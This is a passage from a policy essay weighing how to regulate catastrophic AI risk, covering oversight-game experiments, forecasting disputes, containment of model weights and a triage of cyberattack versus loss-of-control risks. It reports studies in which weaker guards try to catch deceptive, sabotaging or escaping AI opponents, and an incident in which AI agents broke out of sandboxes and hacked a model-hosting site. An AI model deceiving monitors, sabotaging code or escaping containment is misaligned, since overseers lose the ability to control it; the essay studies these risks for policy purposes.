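Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which a weaker "guard" tries to catch or stop a stronger opponent, and measured how the guard's success depends on the gap in general ability. They then estimated the results for a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. At that gap, the stronger player normally wins ten games out of eleven.

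| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than guessing. In the other three games the guard fails about 90% of the time, close to Tegmark's figure. But the researchers had told the opposing models to deceive, and escaping in a story is much easier than escaping from a real company. The paper describes its games as simplified and leaves a realistic estimate of the Compton constant to future work.

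It also shows why a limit needs a unit of time. If a company faces the same risk p of permanently losing control once every τ years, the time until it has a 50% chance of having lost control is:

τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

If a new generation of models appears every six months and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 50% in about 34 years. With a 10% risk per generation, it reaches 50% in a little over three years.

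Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can supply a credible probability. Forecasters can work from past cases, but none resembles extinction by AI. They can also use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

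A good track record does not help much either. A forecaster could be perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1% chance. By the essay's calculation, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that they were worse than a perfect forecaster, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules. Success at predicting elections therefore cannot show whether someone's 1% estimate for extinction should be one in a million.

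This is a strong objection to basing a law on anyone's estimate of the chance of doom, including Tegmark's, but it applies to low estimates too. As a reader commented under the essay, if the forecasts are this unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof, though both positions seem reasonable. Price puts it on people who dismiss a catastrophe, because they might be wrong about something irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because a government should be able to justify its restrictions to the people they disadvantage.

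The Mars rules suggest a way around the missing probability, because they limit the chance of a release rather than the chance of harm. An AI standard could similarly limit something measurable, such as how often a monitoring system misses deliberate sabotage in realistic tests. Meeting that limit would not show that the overall risk was acceptable, but outsiders could check whether a developer had met it, and regulators could publish it before anyone had a finished model to defend.

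### What would count as release

Applying the Mars presumption to AI would mean containing each new model until its developer had shown that it was safe. A Mars sample is released when it leaves the laboratory, but a model could count as released when the developer's staff start using it for their own work, when customers get access over the internet, or when the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run a copy.

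Giving people access to an AI model over the internet is partly reversible. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. No government could do this with published weights, because nobody knows where all the copies are. A thief can also copy weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

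Christiano told Patel that the leading companies' security is not good enough. He thinks that if one of them built a very powerful model and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that the model, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect both.

Containment also has to withstand whatever it contains. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although they were supposed to be in "sandboxes", computing environments cut off from the outside. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were only doing what people had asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right that this was ordinary bad engineering, but the Apollo quarantine also failed for ordinary reasons, and a presumption of containment offers little protection when the containment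 is badly built.

Keeping an AI model fully contained until it is proven safe would cost far more than doing the same with a Mars rock. Scientists can do much of their work on the rock inside the laboratory, but an AI company earns most of its money by letting people use its models. There is also no agreed test for showing that a model is safe enough to release. A more limited form of containment seems practical, in which developers secure the model's weights and restrict access while they test it.

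### Developers as reviewers

Johnson worried that particle physicists had "an effective monopoly on expertise" and could control how people framed questions about risk. AI developers are in a similar position and have much more money at stake.

At CERN, however, the insiders all said the machine was safe, while some of the most alarming statements about AI come from people close to the developers. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano wrote on joining the OpenAI board that the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level".

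Sceptics also suspect that these warnings are biased. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps companies attract investment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which would inflate the field's estimates. LeCun, who runs an AI company himself, says safety researchers often have an agenda, but he also calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In Karanam's survey, the share of researchers who worried most about existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. This is weak evidence that working for a company does not strongly affect researchers' views of the risk.

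The monopoly on expertise is also less complete in AI than at CERN. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues can find weaknesses in a developer's argument without knowing how to build a model. Their main obstacle is a lack of access to the models and the company's records, and a standard could require developers to grant that access.

Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. This resembles the opposing teams that Kent wanted. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful, because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. The ministry's view deserves some weight, but a second team seems more valuable when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

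### A triage test for two AI risks

The older cases suggest five questions for deciding how much attention a risk should get. The first is whether the claim includes a mechanism, and the letters about RHIC show why it needs one. The second is whether measurable signs would appear before a disaster, and the counts of ordinary nuclei at RHIC show why such signs are useful. METI raises two more: whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. The last is what we would lose by adopting a standard if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

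| Question | Cyberattacks with AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a mechanism? | Yes, and attackers already use it | Yes, but nobody has observed the final steps |
| Are there measurable precursors? | Yes, from tests on simulated networks | Some, but models may behave differently in tests |
| Could people undo the harm? | Often, at a high cost | Probably not |
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly people who had no say | Everyone |
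| What would a standard cost? | Little for testing, more for limits on access | Little for reporting and security, a great deal for a halt |

The risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks easily qualifies for regulation. The AI Security Institute's tests measure a capability that regulators can limit, and the damage is already large enough to compare with the cost of a rule. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Preventing a tenth of that difference would save $2.4 billion a year in the United States alone. Savings of that size would justify mandatory testing and limits on access to models that are good at attacking networks.

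Loss of control also deserves a full review, because there is a mechanism by which it could happen, the harm could be permanent, and many specialists think it likely enough to matter. The risk is hard to measure, however. A standard that took effect only after a clear warning might come too late, especially if Christiano is right about the next three years. But halting development would be very expensive, and the case for it depends on probabilities that nobody can yet justify.

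It makes sense to start with standards that would be worth having even if LeCun is right. These include incident reports, access for outside testers and strong security for model weights, which would also protect companies from ordinary theft. Governments could also agree now on which test results would trigger stricter limits, rather than having to negotiate those limits with a company that had already built the model.
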